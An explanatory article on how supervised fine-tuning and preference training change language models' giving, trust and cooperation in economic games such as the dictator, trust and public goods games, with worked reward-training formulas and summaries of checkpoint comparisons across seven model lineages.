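# How instruction tuning and preference training change language models' generosity and trust

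## The games and the stages of training

Developers use instruction tuning and preference training to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers requests. For decades, economists have measured generosity and trust with small games in which people divide or risk real money. Researchers now run language models through the same games, and can use them to test whether the extra training changes how much a model gives away and how readily it trusts a partner.

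Suppose a researcher tells a model that it has $100 and must decide how much to give to a stranger. A base model has learned only to predict the next piece of text, so it continues the instruction as if it were the opening of a document. It may produce an amount, but it may equally produce a second instruction or a paragraph about the history of the experiment. A chat model, which developers have trained further to answer as an assistant, replies with an amount and usually a reason. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put almost the same question to the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 100 monetary units at stake, and it gave away 46.4% on average, well above what people give. We can't attribute this gap to the further training without a fair comparison with the base model, which might have given 20% or 60%. Such a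 comparison is hard to arrange.

### Five games

The $100 case is the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, divides a sum and the other must accept the split. A dictator who cares only about money keeps all $100. The recipient can neither punish nor repay the dictator, so giving cannot be strategic. For this reason, *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) describes the game as a pure measure of prosociality.

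"Pure" is a little strong, as their own theory makes clear. A gift may come from concern for the stranger, or it may come from reluctance to break a social rule, here the rule that the two players should get equal shares. Niszczota and Antoniou borrow a formula for the second motive from the economists Ernst Fehr and Ivo Schurtenberger, in which a player pays a psychic cost that grows with the square of the distance from the norm. Applied to $100 and a norm of $50, a dictator who gives an amount g of up to $50 gets

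u(g) = (100 − g) − γ(50 − g)²

where γ stands for how strongly the dictator feels the norm. The best gift is g = 50 − 1/(2γ), or nothing if that number is negative. With γ at 0.01 the dictator gives nothing, with γ at 0.02 the gift is $25, and with γ at 0.1 it is $45. This dictator cares nothing at all for the stranger. Someone who saw only the $45 could not tell, and the same ambiguity hangs over Llama's 46.4%.

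The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer offers a split of $100, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so the proposer should offer the smallest one allowed, say $1. Real responders often reject low offers, so an offer of $40 can reflect both fairness and fear of rejection. Researchers usually separate the two by also looking at the dictator game, where the other player has no veto. If the same proposer gives $25 there, the remaining $15 looks more like protection against rejection than kindness.

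The trust game dates from a 1995 experiment by Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe. As Johnson and Mislin describe it in *Cultures of Kindness*, a sender and a receiver each start with $10. The sender can pass any part of this to the receiver. The experimenter triples the amount passed, and the receiver can return any part of the tripled money. If the sender passes all $10, the receiver gets $30. If the receiver then returns $15, the sender finishes with $15 and the receiver with $25. A receiver who cares only about money returns nothing, so a sender who foresees this sends nothing and both finish with $10. Economists use the amount sent to measure trust and the share returned to measure trustworthiness.

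The amount a sender passes may reflect more than trust. A sender who passes $6 may expect a return, may like the idea of a stranger getting $18, or may enjoy a gamble. Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, separated these motives by comparing three games. One was the trust game. Another kept the sender's choice and the tripling but gave the receiver no way to send anything back, so a transfer could not be a sign of trust. The difference between the amounts sent in these two games is therefore the evidence for trust, as the teaching site EconPort explains. The third game made the receiver an ordinary dictator, to show how much of a "return" is kindness rather than repayment. Johnson and Mislin report that 63% of Cox's senders passed money even when none could come back, and 41% of the receivers gave something as dictators.

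Researchers disagree about how much of ordinary sending reflects trust. Johnson and Mislin conclude from small laboratory experiments that people send mainly because they expect a return. In *The determinants of trust*, Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024) studied 7,236 people in representative samples from six countries and found that giving in a dictator game was the strongest correlate of sending, accounting for 13% of its variation. Expected returns and risk tolerance also predicted sending, but less well. However, the study measured expectations with one unpaid question about a transfer of five units, which may be too crude to capture their full effect. On either account, a model that sends more after training has not necessarily become more trusting.

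In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time. For example, each might be able to pay $2 to give the other $5. If both pay, each gains $3, and if neither pays, neither gains anything. If only one pays, that player loses $2 and the other gains $5. Not paying saves a player $2 whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both keep their money and miss the $3 each could have gained.

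The public goods game extends this tension to a group. In the version that Kovacs and colleagues ran, four players hold 10 units each, and the experimenters multiply whatever goes into a common project by 1.6 and share it equally. Each unit contributed returns only 0.4 to the player who gave it, so a player earns the most by contributing nothing. If everyone contributes everything, all finish with 16 units instead of 10. If one player contributes nothing and the other three contribute everything, the free rider finishes with 22 units and the others with 12.

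In both games the cooperation rate, meaning the share of decisions in which players choose the cooperative action, depends on both players' concern for others and their beliefs about what the others will do. To address the role of beliefs, Kovacs and colleagues asked each person how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the rest of the group. People whose contributions rise steeply with the group's average are conditional cooperators, meaning they give if others give.

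Repeating a game adds another motive for cooperating. In *CoopShift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for 200 rounds, with prompts giving a 99% chance of another round. At that rate a player can expect about 99 more rounds. In the $2-for-$5 game, cheating a partner who pays gains an extra $2 once, but if the partner then never pays again, it costs $3 in every later round. Cooperation in a long game can therefore be purely self-interested, and a low cooperation rate can mean that the players failed to resume cooperating after one cheated early on, rather than that they were selfish.

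### What people do

Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis is the standard reference for giving in dictator games. It found that dictators give about 28% of the endowment on average and that 64% give something. Zhang and colleagues use the 28% figure for comparison. The average depends on procedure. In experiments from the 1990s, giving fell by about half when even the experimenter could not tell who had made each choice.

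For the trust game, Johnson and Mislin pooled 84 replications from 29 countries, with 11,913 players. On average, senders passed 51% of their endowment and receivers returned 37% of the money available. When the amount sent is tripled, a sender breaks even if the receiver returns a third of the tripled sum, so at the average return rate a sender got back roughly $1.10 for each dollar sent. Results varied widely, with the mean amount sent in a single replication ranging from 9% to 89% of the endowment.

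| Measure | Average among people |
|---|---|
| Given in the dictator game | about 28% |
| Sent in the trust game | about 51% |
| Returned in the trust game, as a share of the tripled transfer | about 37% |

In the six-country sample of Kovacs and colleagues, trustors sent 60% and trustees returned 34%. The 34% can't be compared directly with the slightly higher return rate in the meta-analysis, because Kovacs and colleagues counted the trustee's own 10 units as part of what the trustee could return. After a transfer of 5 units, the trustee holds 25, and 34% of that is 8.5 units, more than half of the 15 that the transfer produced.

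*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011), a larger version of the meta-analysis, covers 162 replications and more than 23,000 participants. The amount people send depends significantly on whether payment is random and whether the counterpart is simulated. This matters when comparing people with language models, because most experiments on models involve no payment and a partner who exists only in the prompt. The human averages are still useful as reference points, but a gap of a few percentage points between a model and people means very little.

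Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave 46.4% as dictator but invested only 16.4% of its endowment when Zhang and colleagues made it the investor in a trust game. People do the reverse, sending about half in the trust game and giving little more than a quarter as dictators. For this one chat model, at least, results on giving are no guide to trust, or vice versa.

### From base model to chat model

Training starts with the base stage, in which a developer trains the model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. This text depicts both generous people and swindlers, and almost certainly includes economics papers on the dictator game. Because a base model can continue any of this text, and the prompt changes which continuations are likely, the model has no single character whose generosity one could measure.

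The next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is usually the first step in making a base model follow instructions. The developer collects requests with example answers and trains the model to produce the answers. The model is still trained to predict text, but the text is now written as an assistant doing what a user asked.

The next stage is preference training, in which a rater (a person or another model) sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a reward model to these choices and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model without a separate reward model, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

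Many developers describe the target of this stage as "helpful and harmless". Helpful answers do what the user wanted, clearly and accurately. Harmless answers avoid insults, prejudice and help with causing injury. Raters judge text, and the reward doesn't depend on money kept or given away, so any effect on how much a model gives in the dictator game is a side effect of learning to write answers that raters like.

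Predicting how raters would want money divided is partly guesswork, but Niszczota and Antoniou offer a hint. They asked a representative British sample to rate how appropriate each way of splitting £10 was, with a bonus for matching the most common rating. Participants judged the same offers less appropriate when the dictator was a language model acting on a person's behalf than when it was a human. If raters apply that standard in preference training, they will seldom prefer an answer that keeps the whole $100, but the survey did not test whether they apply it.

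The most recent addition to training is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and programs that must pass tests. It rewards the model for correct answers rather than for answers people like. This training typically contributes much to reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. It gives them practice in the kind of calculation a player in a public goods game uses to work out that each unit contributed returns 0.4 units to the contributor.

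Post-training means everything after the base stage. Developers sometimes release saved versions, or checkpoints, from several stages of one model's training, and the checkpoints that descend from the same base model form a lineage. OLMo-3-7B is one of the seven lineages in Liu and colleagues' experiment, with a base, an SFT and a DPO checkpoint. Comparisons within a lineage are the best evidence of what training does, because the starting point is the same. However, the final checkpoints of the seven lineages come from different methods: DPO, RLHF, and group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to a question against each other. An average over all seven therefore combines different kinds of reward.

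### How to read a choice from a model

Researchers can ask a chat model for its choice, but they have to extract the choice from a base model. There are two common ways to do this.

One way to read a model's decision is to sample a continuation and look for the decision in it. Liu and colleagues had each checkpoint write a short rationale and then select a label for one of the legal actions. They drew 20 such answers for each one-shot version of a game because sampling is partly random. The procedure is the same for every checkpoint, but one that writes coherently about payoffs benefits more from the rationale than one that writes incoherently, because the rationale becomes part of the text from which the model picks its action.

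The other way is to stop the prompt just before the answer and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answer words. Suppose label A means "contribute" and label B means "keep", and the model gives A a probability of 0.06 and B a probability of 0.02. Dividing A's probability by the sum of the two gives a cooperation rate of 75%. But the model put 92% of its probability on words other than A and B, so the 75% is based on only the remaining 8%. This is more likely to happen with a base model, which has not been trained to answer in the requested form. Amounts of money are also harder to measure this way, because a model may produce "50" in two pieces, so the probability of "5" as a first piece belongs partly to $5 and partly to $50.

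Prompt format can distort the comparison even when the extraction works. Chat models learn from conversations with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. If a researcher includes these markers for the chat model but not for the base model, the two receive different prompts, which may cause a difference that looks like an effect of training. If the researcher leaves them out for both, the chat model receives a format that its chat training did not use. No choice is neutral, so a careful study tries more than one.

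Small changes in wording also affect giving. When Zhang and colleagues changed one word of the instructions, so that Llama was told to be selfish instead of generous, its average giving fell from 49.1% to 22.1%. With a neutral prompt it gave 46.4%, so this chat model gives almost as much by default as when told to be generous.

The most difficult case is a model that does not follow the game at all. A model that picks between two labels at random cooperates half the time, which can easily be more often than a model that understands the incentive to free-ride. A model that always picks the first label will seem cooperative or selfish depending on the order of the options. Researchers can detect this bias by swapping the labels. They can detect random choice by changing the payoffs, because a model that responds to the game should contribute less as contributing gets more expensive, while a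 random one will not change its behavior.

### Three claims about training

The simplest claim is that training raises giving and trust. If so, checkpoints trained from a base model should give more in the dictator game and send more in the trust game than the base model does. Chat models that give nearly half offer some support for this, but Liu and colleagues found that post-trained checkpoints cooperated less on average than their base models in long repeated games where the models could see forty past rounds.

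A different claim is that training narrows choices to the equal split. The average amount given can stay the same even when this happens. A base model whose answers are spread evenly from $0 to $100 gives $50 on average, as does a chat model that answers $50 every time. To test the claim, researchers need to measure how often models give exactly half, preferably also in games where half is no longer the obvious division, for instance because each dollar given is worth four to the recipient.

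The last claim is that training makes models exploitable, meaning that they lose money, their own or that of the person they act for, to a partner who takes advantage of their concessions or trust. Generosity alone does not establish this, because the recipient in a dictator game does nothing to exploit the model, and the person it acts for may have wanted it to give. The evidence has to come from games against a partner who takes without giving. In the $2-for-$5 game, a model that keeps paying such a partner for ten rounds loses $20 and the partner gains $50, while a model that starts out just as generous but stops after the first betrayal loses $2.

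## Why training might change how much a model gives

Preference training could raise a model's average gift, narrow the range of its gifts, or both. A standard result in RLHF theory gives the size of each effect for any set of rater scores, but the scores themselves have to come from elsewhere. Researchers often assume that raters like generous answers. The evidence for this is thin, and some other explanations of why giving might change don't depend on it.

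### How rewards change probabilities

If a developer trained a model only to earn the highest possible reward, the model would learn to give the top-scoring answer every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that this would happen even if only 51% of raters preferred that answer. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is usually the SFT checkpoint. For a given prompt, they look for the probabilities π that maximize

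J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) ln[π(x)/π0(x)]

Here x is a possible answer, and both sums run over all possible answers. π0(x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer x, and π(x) is the probability after training. The reward r(x) is the reward model's score for the answer. β is a positive number that sets how strongly change from the starting model is penalized. The second sum, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if training changes nothing and grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more.

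At the best π, shifting a sliver of probability from one answer to another can't raise J. The gain per unit of probability added to answer x is r(x) − β ln[π(x)/π0(x)] − β, so this quantity must be the same for every answer. That means ln[π(x)/π0(x)] equals r(x)/β plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives

π*(x) ∝ π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

The star marks the best solution, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each answer by the total over all answers makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward, so probability shifts towards answers with higher rewards. If β is large, the factors are all close to one and the probabilities change little. DPO is designed to reach the same solution.

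An invented example shows how reward training can change giving. People's gifts in dictator games tend to cluster at zero and at half, according to *Hiring Intrinsically Motivated Agents* (2025), so suppose a base model gives $0, $25, $50 or $100 out of $100 with probabilities of 30, 20, 40 and 10%. Its average gift is $35. A developer applies reward training directly to this model, with rewards of 0, 0.5, 1 and 0.8 for the four gifts and β at 0.25. The factors exp(r/β) are 1, 7.4, 54.6 and 24.5. Multiplying them by the starting probabilities gives 0.30, 1.48, 21.84 and 2.45, and dividing by the total of 26.07 gives new probabilities of about 1, 6, 84 and 9%. The average gift rises to about $53, and the standard deviation falls from $30 to about $17.

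Other rewards can move the average and the spread separately. The table keeps the same starting model and the same β.

| Rewards for giving $0, $25, $50, $100 | Probabilities (%) | Mean gift | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30, 20, 40, 10 | $35 | $30 |
| 0, 0.5, 1, 0.8 | 1, 6, 84, 9 | $53 | $17 |
| 0, 1, 0.75, 0 | 2, 56, 42, 1 | $35 | $14 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 18, 12, 24, 45 | $60 | $39 |

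When raters dislike both very small and very large gifts, preference training halves the spread of the model's gifts without changing the average. Rewarding only the most generous answer raises the average by $25 and makes the gifts more varied than before.

The separation is even cleaner when gifts follow a bell curve and the reward falls with the square of the distance from some favored amount. *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) gives separate formulas for the new mean and the new spread, and the favored amount appears only in the formula for the mean. For example, if gifts start with a mean of $35 and a standard deviation of $30, and we ignore the limits at $0 and $100, one value of β reduces the standard deviation to $21 whether raters favor giving $50 or nothing. The mean rises to $42.50 in the first case and falls to $17.50 in the second. A narrower spread of gifts is therefore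 not evidence that training has made a model more generous.

Raters see the whole text of a response, not just the amount of money it gives. Suppose the starting model tends to give $50 with a clear, courteous explanation and $10 with a curt one. If raters reward only the explanation, training will make $50 more likely, even if no rater has a view on how to divide money.

### Collapse towards the dominant answer

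GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that a loss of variety is built into this objective under common settings. The formula implies that the ratio between the probabilities of two answers a and b after training is

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π0(a)/π0(b)] · exp([r(a) − r(b)]/β)

so a small gap in reward can become a very large gap in probability. In the invented example, the starting model gives $50 four times as often as $100, and raters score $50 higher by 0.2. With β at 0.25, the ratio grows from 4 to about 9. With β at 0.05, it grows to more than 200, and the model gives exactly half 99.5% of the time. The project summary for *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* mentions a β of 0.001 as an example of weak regularization, at which only one answer would in effect survive.

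If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential is one and the starting ratio doesn't change. If raters liked $50 and $100 equally, the ratio would stay at four to one whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues stress this case because tasks with checkable answers give every correct answer the same reward. It matters less for gifts, which have no correct answer. For giving, their argument depends mainly on a low β and on the rewards being far enough apart. With β at 1 and the original rewards, the model in the example would give half only 56% of the time, and the standard deviation would be $27, barely below its starting value.

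Xiao and colleagues are concerned about a different gap, between the model's answers and the balance of opinion among raters. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer an equal split to keeping everything, and that the starting model chooses the equal split 90% of the time when it picks between the two. With β at 1, the trained model chooses the equal split with probability

(0.9 × 0.6)/(0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.93

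If 60% of raters preferred keeping everything instead, the model would still split equally 86% of the time. In both cases, the starting model's habits affect the result more than the raters' preferences do. As the starting model's probability of splitting equally approaches 0% or 100%, the minority view disappears, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse.

The derivation assumes that the reward model captures the raters' preferences exactly, that a standard formula (the Bradley–Terry model) converts the difference in reward between two answers into the probability that raters prefer one of them, and that training reaches the true optimum. It also assumes that a model should mix its answers in the same proportions as raters' opinions, so a developer who wants the best-liked answer every time would not see a bias here.

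The collapse also requires a starting model that heavily favors one answer over the other. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the starting model often put nearly all of its probability on one answer of the pair, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is part of the reason, since a long answer's probability is the product of many word probabilities and is therefore far lower than a short answer's. "$50" and "$25" are the same length, so the starting probabilities of two gifts are probably less extreme than those of two free-form answers.

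"Collapse" is also a strong word for what the formula implies, because every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability at the optimum, according to a corollary in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025). Real training can miss that optimum, however. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a network that can't represent the ideal mixture of answers will tend to settle on a handful of highly rewarded ones when β is small. Developers also often stop training early, which can leave the model's answers less concentrated than they would be at the optimum.

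The pressure to narrow the range of answers comes from the reward stage. SFT trains the model to match a set of example answers, so if half of the examples give $50 and half give nothing, a model that learns them perfectly will give $50 half the time and nothing the other half. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a different objective from reward training's, because it spreads probability over everything in the target data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites some experimental support for the distinction. In that earlier work, SFT preserved the diversity of answers and DPO reduced it, until 40 to 79% of the questions in one test produced answers with only a single meaning. Those were factual questions, though, and SFT would narrow giving too if nearly all of its example answers recommended sharing equally.

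This theory doesn't favor generous answers in particular, and answers may narrow even if raters have no opinion about money. Raters tend to prefer familiar, typical text, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names as a cause of lost variety. Suppose that raters in the example reward only familiarity, so that r(x) = β ln π0(x). The formula then squares each starting probability before rescaling, and the model gives $0, $25, $50 and $100 with probabilities of 30, 13, 53 and 3%. Equal splits become more common, but the average gift falls slightly, to $33. With the same raters, a base model that usually kept everything would give even less.

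### Do raters favor generous splits?

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, use the same formula to explain why base models predict people's choices in long games better than post-trained models do. They suppose that raters approve of cooperative, fair and socially appropriate answers, so training gives models a normative bias towards what people endorse and away from what they do. This is plausible, but they compared models' predictions and did not measure what raters approve of.

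A change in giving after preference training doesn't establish that the training rewarded generosity, because a reward can be calculated from the difference between any two models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under mild conditions, any model can be treated as the reward-trained version of any other. The implied reward for a response x is β ln[π2(x)/π1(x)] plus a constant, where π1(x) and π2(x) are the probabilities that the original and trained models give x, and β is a scaling factor. If supervised fine-tuning alone raised equal splits from 40% to 84%, this calculation would still return a "reward" for equal splits, even though no rater had compared any responses. Evidence that preference training rewarded generosity therefore has to come from the raters' choices or the reward models themselves.

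The available audits of preference data suggest that raters' comparisons were rarely about money. *Value Imprint* (2024) classified the values in three datasets used for RLHF, including Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless answers, and found that wisdom, knowledge and information seeking were the most common. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated the stances of answers on topics such as immigration and abortion in two widely used preference datasets. Preferred and rejected answers had similar stances, and most pairs differed mainly in length, tone or style. If preferred and rejected answers about sharing money also have similar stances, raters' choices contain little direct information about generosity, and any effect on giving would come through style.

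Bhatia and colleagues also generated pairs of answers that disagreed, one supporting a position and the other opposing it, and labeled one side as preferred. DPO strengthened a stance that SFT had already made common and moved models only part of the way towards an uncommon one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method often used for RLHF, left the Llama model's stance on immigration almost unchanged, and stances moved further when the researchers lowered β. A consistent preference for generous splits could therefore change how much a model gives, but the size of the change would depend on the method, β and how common generous splits already were.

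Evidence from reward models is more relevant, though still indirect. Christian and colleagues had ten leading open reward models, each built on Llama or Gemma, score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Words about relationships, such as "love" and "compassion", filled on average five of the top ten places for the Gemma-based models and almost four for the Llama-based ones. The Llama-based models ranked words about fairness higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and words about care lower. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) analyzed a reward model's internal features and found that one for ethical considerations, such as privacy and respect, was among those that rise with human preference.

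A reward model that scores "compassion" highly may or may not score "I would give the stranger $50" above "I would keep the $100". The differences between Llama and Gemma appeared even when Christian and colleagues trained reward models on identical preference data, and they matched differences between the underlying pretrained models. So if a reward model does score some splits above others, that preference could come from pretraining and not from the raters.

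Nobody appears to have directly measured how raters or reward models score divisions of money. A researcher could easily do this with open reward models by writing one reply to the dictator game, changing only the amount given from $0 to $100, and recording the score at each step. They could then repeat the test with different wordings and with prompts that ask the model to earn as much as it can. Without such a test, the claim that preference training rewards generosity is a reasonable guess. If it is right, the preference-trained checkpoint should give more than the SFT checkpoint. Telling the model to earn money might remove this effect, depending on whether raters reward sharing even when the user asked for profit.

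### Other explanations

Pretraining text may already contain the sharing norm, since it includes parents telling children to share and economics papers reporting even splits. If so, a base model should often give half as soon as a researcher can get a usable answer from it, and later training should mainly make that answer easier to obtain. A stated goal should still affect how much even a base model gives, because in ordinary text a character who wants to get rich usually acts accordingly. Christian and colleagues found that values in reward models go back to pretraining, which makes this explanation more credible. But the human pattern also includes keeping everything, and text about people's choices should teach a model that too, so something else has to explain why a chat model would rarely do it.

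Another possibility is that SFT teaches the model to write as an assistant, which has no use for money. The example answers in SFT are helpful to other people and seldom defend the writer's own interests. If so, giving should rise sharply at SFT, before any preference training, and it should be higher when the prompt addresses the model as an assistant than when it asks the model to play a person with bills to pay. An instruction to earn as much as possible should remove most of the effect, because it gives the model a reason to keep the money.

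The experiments in *Value Drifts* support the timing, because in most cases SFT changed models' stances much more than later preference training on the standard datasets did. SFT on real user conversations raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. SFT on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, instead raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points. As an exception, one preference training method raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. These experiments measured opinions in text, which could easily change without changing how much a model gives. The assistant account also cannot explain equal splits without a sharing norm, because a player with no use for money has no reason to stop at half and could hand over all $100.

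Post-training could raise or lower giving by making a model more likely to pursue whatever goal the prompt states. If the prompt tells the player to maximize its own earnings, giving should fall at SFT and keep falling at any later stage that improves instruction-following. If the prompt asks for a fair outcome, giving should rise. If the prompt states no goal, this explanation makes no prediction, and something else must determine how much the model gives.

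Existing tests that tell a model what goal to pursue mostly use finished chat models. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023) found that older GPT models consistently offered nothing in the dictator game when given selfish or competitive roles, but offered something when given cooperative ones. By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still gave about half its usual amount when Zhang and colleagues told it to be selfish. Neither result includes the base model, so neither shows which stage of training is responsible for how the models responded.

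Liu and colleagues have checkpoints from each stage, and their prompts for repeated play set the goal of earning as many points as possible in the long run. Showing a model more past rounds lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points more in the final checkpoints than in the base models, and about 7 of those points were already present after SFT. This timing counts against raters' preferences as the main explanation. It can't separate the effect of the assistant role from that of instruction-following, because SFT introduces both. The result also covers only how models respond to a partner's record, and giving in a one-shot game might change at a different stage.

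Another test gave each checkpoint the same past records and changed only the instructions about the future. One version announced a final round. The other gave a 99% chance of another round, said that later rounds would show the player's actions, and stated the long-run goal. In a game where players share a limited resource, the second version raised restraint by 6 percentage points in base models, 14 after SFT and 25 in the final checkpoints. The instruction-following account predicts this steady growth, but it did not appear in the public goods game, where the changes were close to zero in base models, +2.5 points after SFT and −3.9 in the final checkpoints. Because the instructions changed both the goal and the prospect of future rounds, even the clearer result does not isolate the effect of the goal.

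Liu and colleagues followed the Nemotron-Cascade lineage through seven training stages. After its developers followed RLHF with reinforcement learning for instruction-following, cooperation rose in both repeated and one-shot games. A model that got better at pursuing long-run points might cooperate more with a partner it will meet again, but this doesn't explain the rise in one-shot games, where a player who wants points usually does better by not cooperating.

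## Base and post-trained checkpoints playing the same games

Researchers can isolate the effect of post-training by having a base model and the checkpoints trained from it play the same games. Liu and colleagues did this in *CoopShift* with 21 checkpoints from seven lineages. When the models could see forty past rounds, the post-trained checkpoints cooperated less than the base models on average in every game that offered a choice between cooperating and not. In the public goods game, however, post-training raised contributions in four of the seven lineages. The average fell because of three lineages whose base models contributed almost every time, whatever the payoffs.

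### The memory curse

*CoopShift* grew out of an earlier experiment on memory. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80. They tested seven released models, including Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B, in four games.

Showing models a longer record of past rounds often lowered cooperation, even though players can reward cooperation and punish cheating only if they know what happened. With no record, most of the models cooperated very little in the public goods and trust games, and two visible rounds raised cooperation sharply. As the record grew longer, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game and stayed at 95% or above in the other ten. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma dropped from 92% with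 two visible rounds to 21% with eighty. Larger models did not reliably avoid this decline. In the public goods game, Llama-3.3-70B contributed almost every time with any record above zero rounds, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B's rate fell from 75% to 4%.

A longer record also makes a longer prompt, which might confuse a model regardless of what the record contains. To separate the effects of length and content, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in trust games with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the content of the record matters. The test doesn't show whether the models had regained confidence in their partners or were continuing a pattern in the text, since 78 cooperative rounds could lead to either.

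Written reasoning usually made the decline worse. With 80 visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every decision when it answered directly and in only 7% when it reasoned first. This is an extreme case because the researchers chose the game that strained each model most.

They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on explanations from the public goods game that looked ahead to future rounds. With 80 visible rounds, its contributions rose from 50% to almost 100%, and its cooperation in the trust game, which was not part of the fine-tuning, rose from 35% to 100%. The researchers take this as evidence that thinking about the future protects cooperation. But 98% of the selected explanations ended in a decision to cooperate, so Mistral may have learned to cooperate rather than to look ahead.

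None of these tests compared base models with post-trained ones, so they left open where in training the decline begins.

### Seven lineages and seven games

*CoopShift* takes three checkpoints from each lineage: the base model, the SFT checkpoint, and a later one trained on preferences or rewards. Liu and colleagues call the later checkpoint "Aligned", but the label covers very different training. It refers to DPO for OLMo-3-7B, SmolLM2-1.7B, Zephyr-7B (based on Mistral-7B) and Tülu-3-8B (based on Llama-3.1-8B). It refers to RLHF for InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-Cascade-8B (based on Qwen3-8B), and to reinforcement learning for mathematics for DeepSeekMath-7B. All 21 checkpoints are small by current standards, with at most about 8 billion parameters.

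In three of the games, a player always earns more in a single round by not cooperating. These are the public goods game, a donation game and a resource game. The donation game is a prisoner's dilemma for three players. In one version, each player starts with 2 points and can give up 0.6 so that each of the other two gains 0.6. If everyone gives, all three finish with 2.6 points, but any one of them would gain another 0.6 by not giving. In the resource game, three players each take a little or a lot from a common pool, and every unit is worth less as the group takes more. With one set of payoffs, each player earns 3.3 points if all three take a little and 2.7 if all three take a lot, but an individual always earns more by taking a lot.

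In the other two symmetric games with a yes-or-no choice, a player can earn more by cooperating. In the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer is enough to give everyone, say, 4 points, but each volunteer loses 1.5, so a player should volunteer if they expect nobody else to. In the assurance game, players choose between a guaranteed 3 points and a joint project that gives them 3.6 if enough of them join and nothing otherwise, so a player who expects the others to join should do the same.

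The traveler's dilemma asks two players to name an amount. If they name the same amount, both receive it. Otherwise, the player who named the lower amount receives it plus a bonus, and the other receives the lower amount minus a penalty. In one version, players who both name 9 get 9 points each, but if one names 8 and the other 9, the first gets 9.7 and the second 6.3. The remaining game is a trust game with one investor and two trustees.

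The researchers varied the payoffs to make 84 settings across the seven games. Besides making one-shot decisions, each checkpoint played every setting in ten runs of 200 rounds, five with the previous two rounds visible and five with the previous forty. Each checkpoint played against copies of itself, so one that cooperated less also faced less cooperative partners. The results therefore don't show how a trained model would treat a person or a different model.

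### Cooperation with forty visible rounds

The table gives average cooperation rates with forty visible rounds, weighting the seven lineages equally.

| Game | Base | SFT | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Public goods | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance | 87% | 76% | 78% |

The gap between base and post-trained models was largest in the donation game. Base models consistently gave in about 54% of decisions, while SFT checkpoints gave in 13 to 16% and final checkpoints in 9 to 12%, depending on the payoffs. The gap was also consistent across payoffs. In the 68 settings with a yes-or-no choice, which include those of the trust game, the SFT average was below the base average in 66 and the final average was below it in 64.

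In the traveler's dilemma, post-trained models claimed more than base models. On a scale from 0 (the lowest allowed claim) to 100 (the highest), the average claim was 40 in base models, 67 after SFT and 62 in final checkpoints. The higher claims could reflect more cooperation, since two players who both claim a lot do well together. They could also come from a player trying to get as much money as possible without considering the partner's claim.

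A lower cooperation rate does not always reduce the group's payoff. In the volunteer's dilemma with a benefit of 4 points and a cost of 1.5, three players who each volunteer 98% of the time earn about 2.53 points each, because all three nearly always volunteer when one would be enough. If they each volunteered independently 40% of the time, there would sometimes be no volunteer, but they would bear the cost less often and earn about 2.54 points each.

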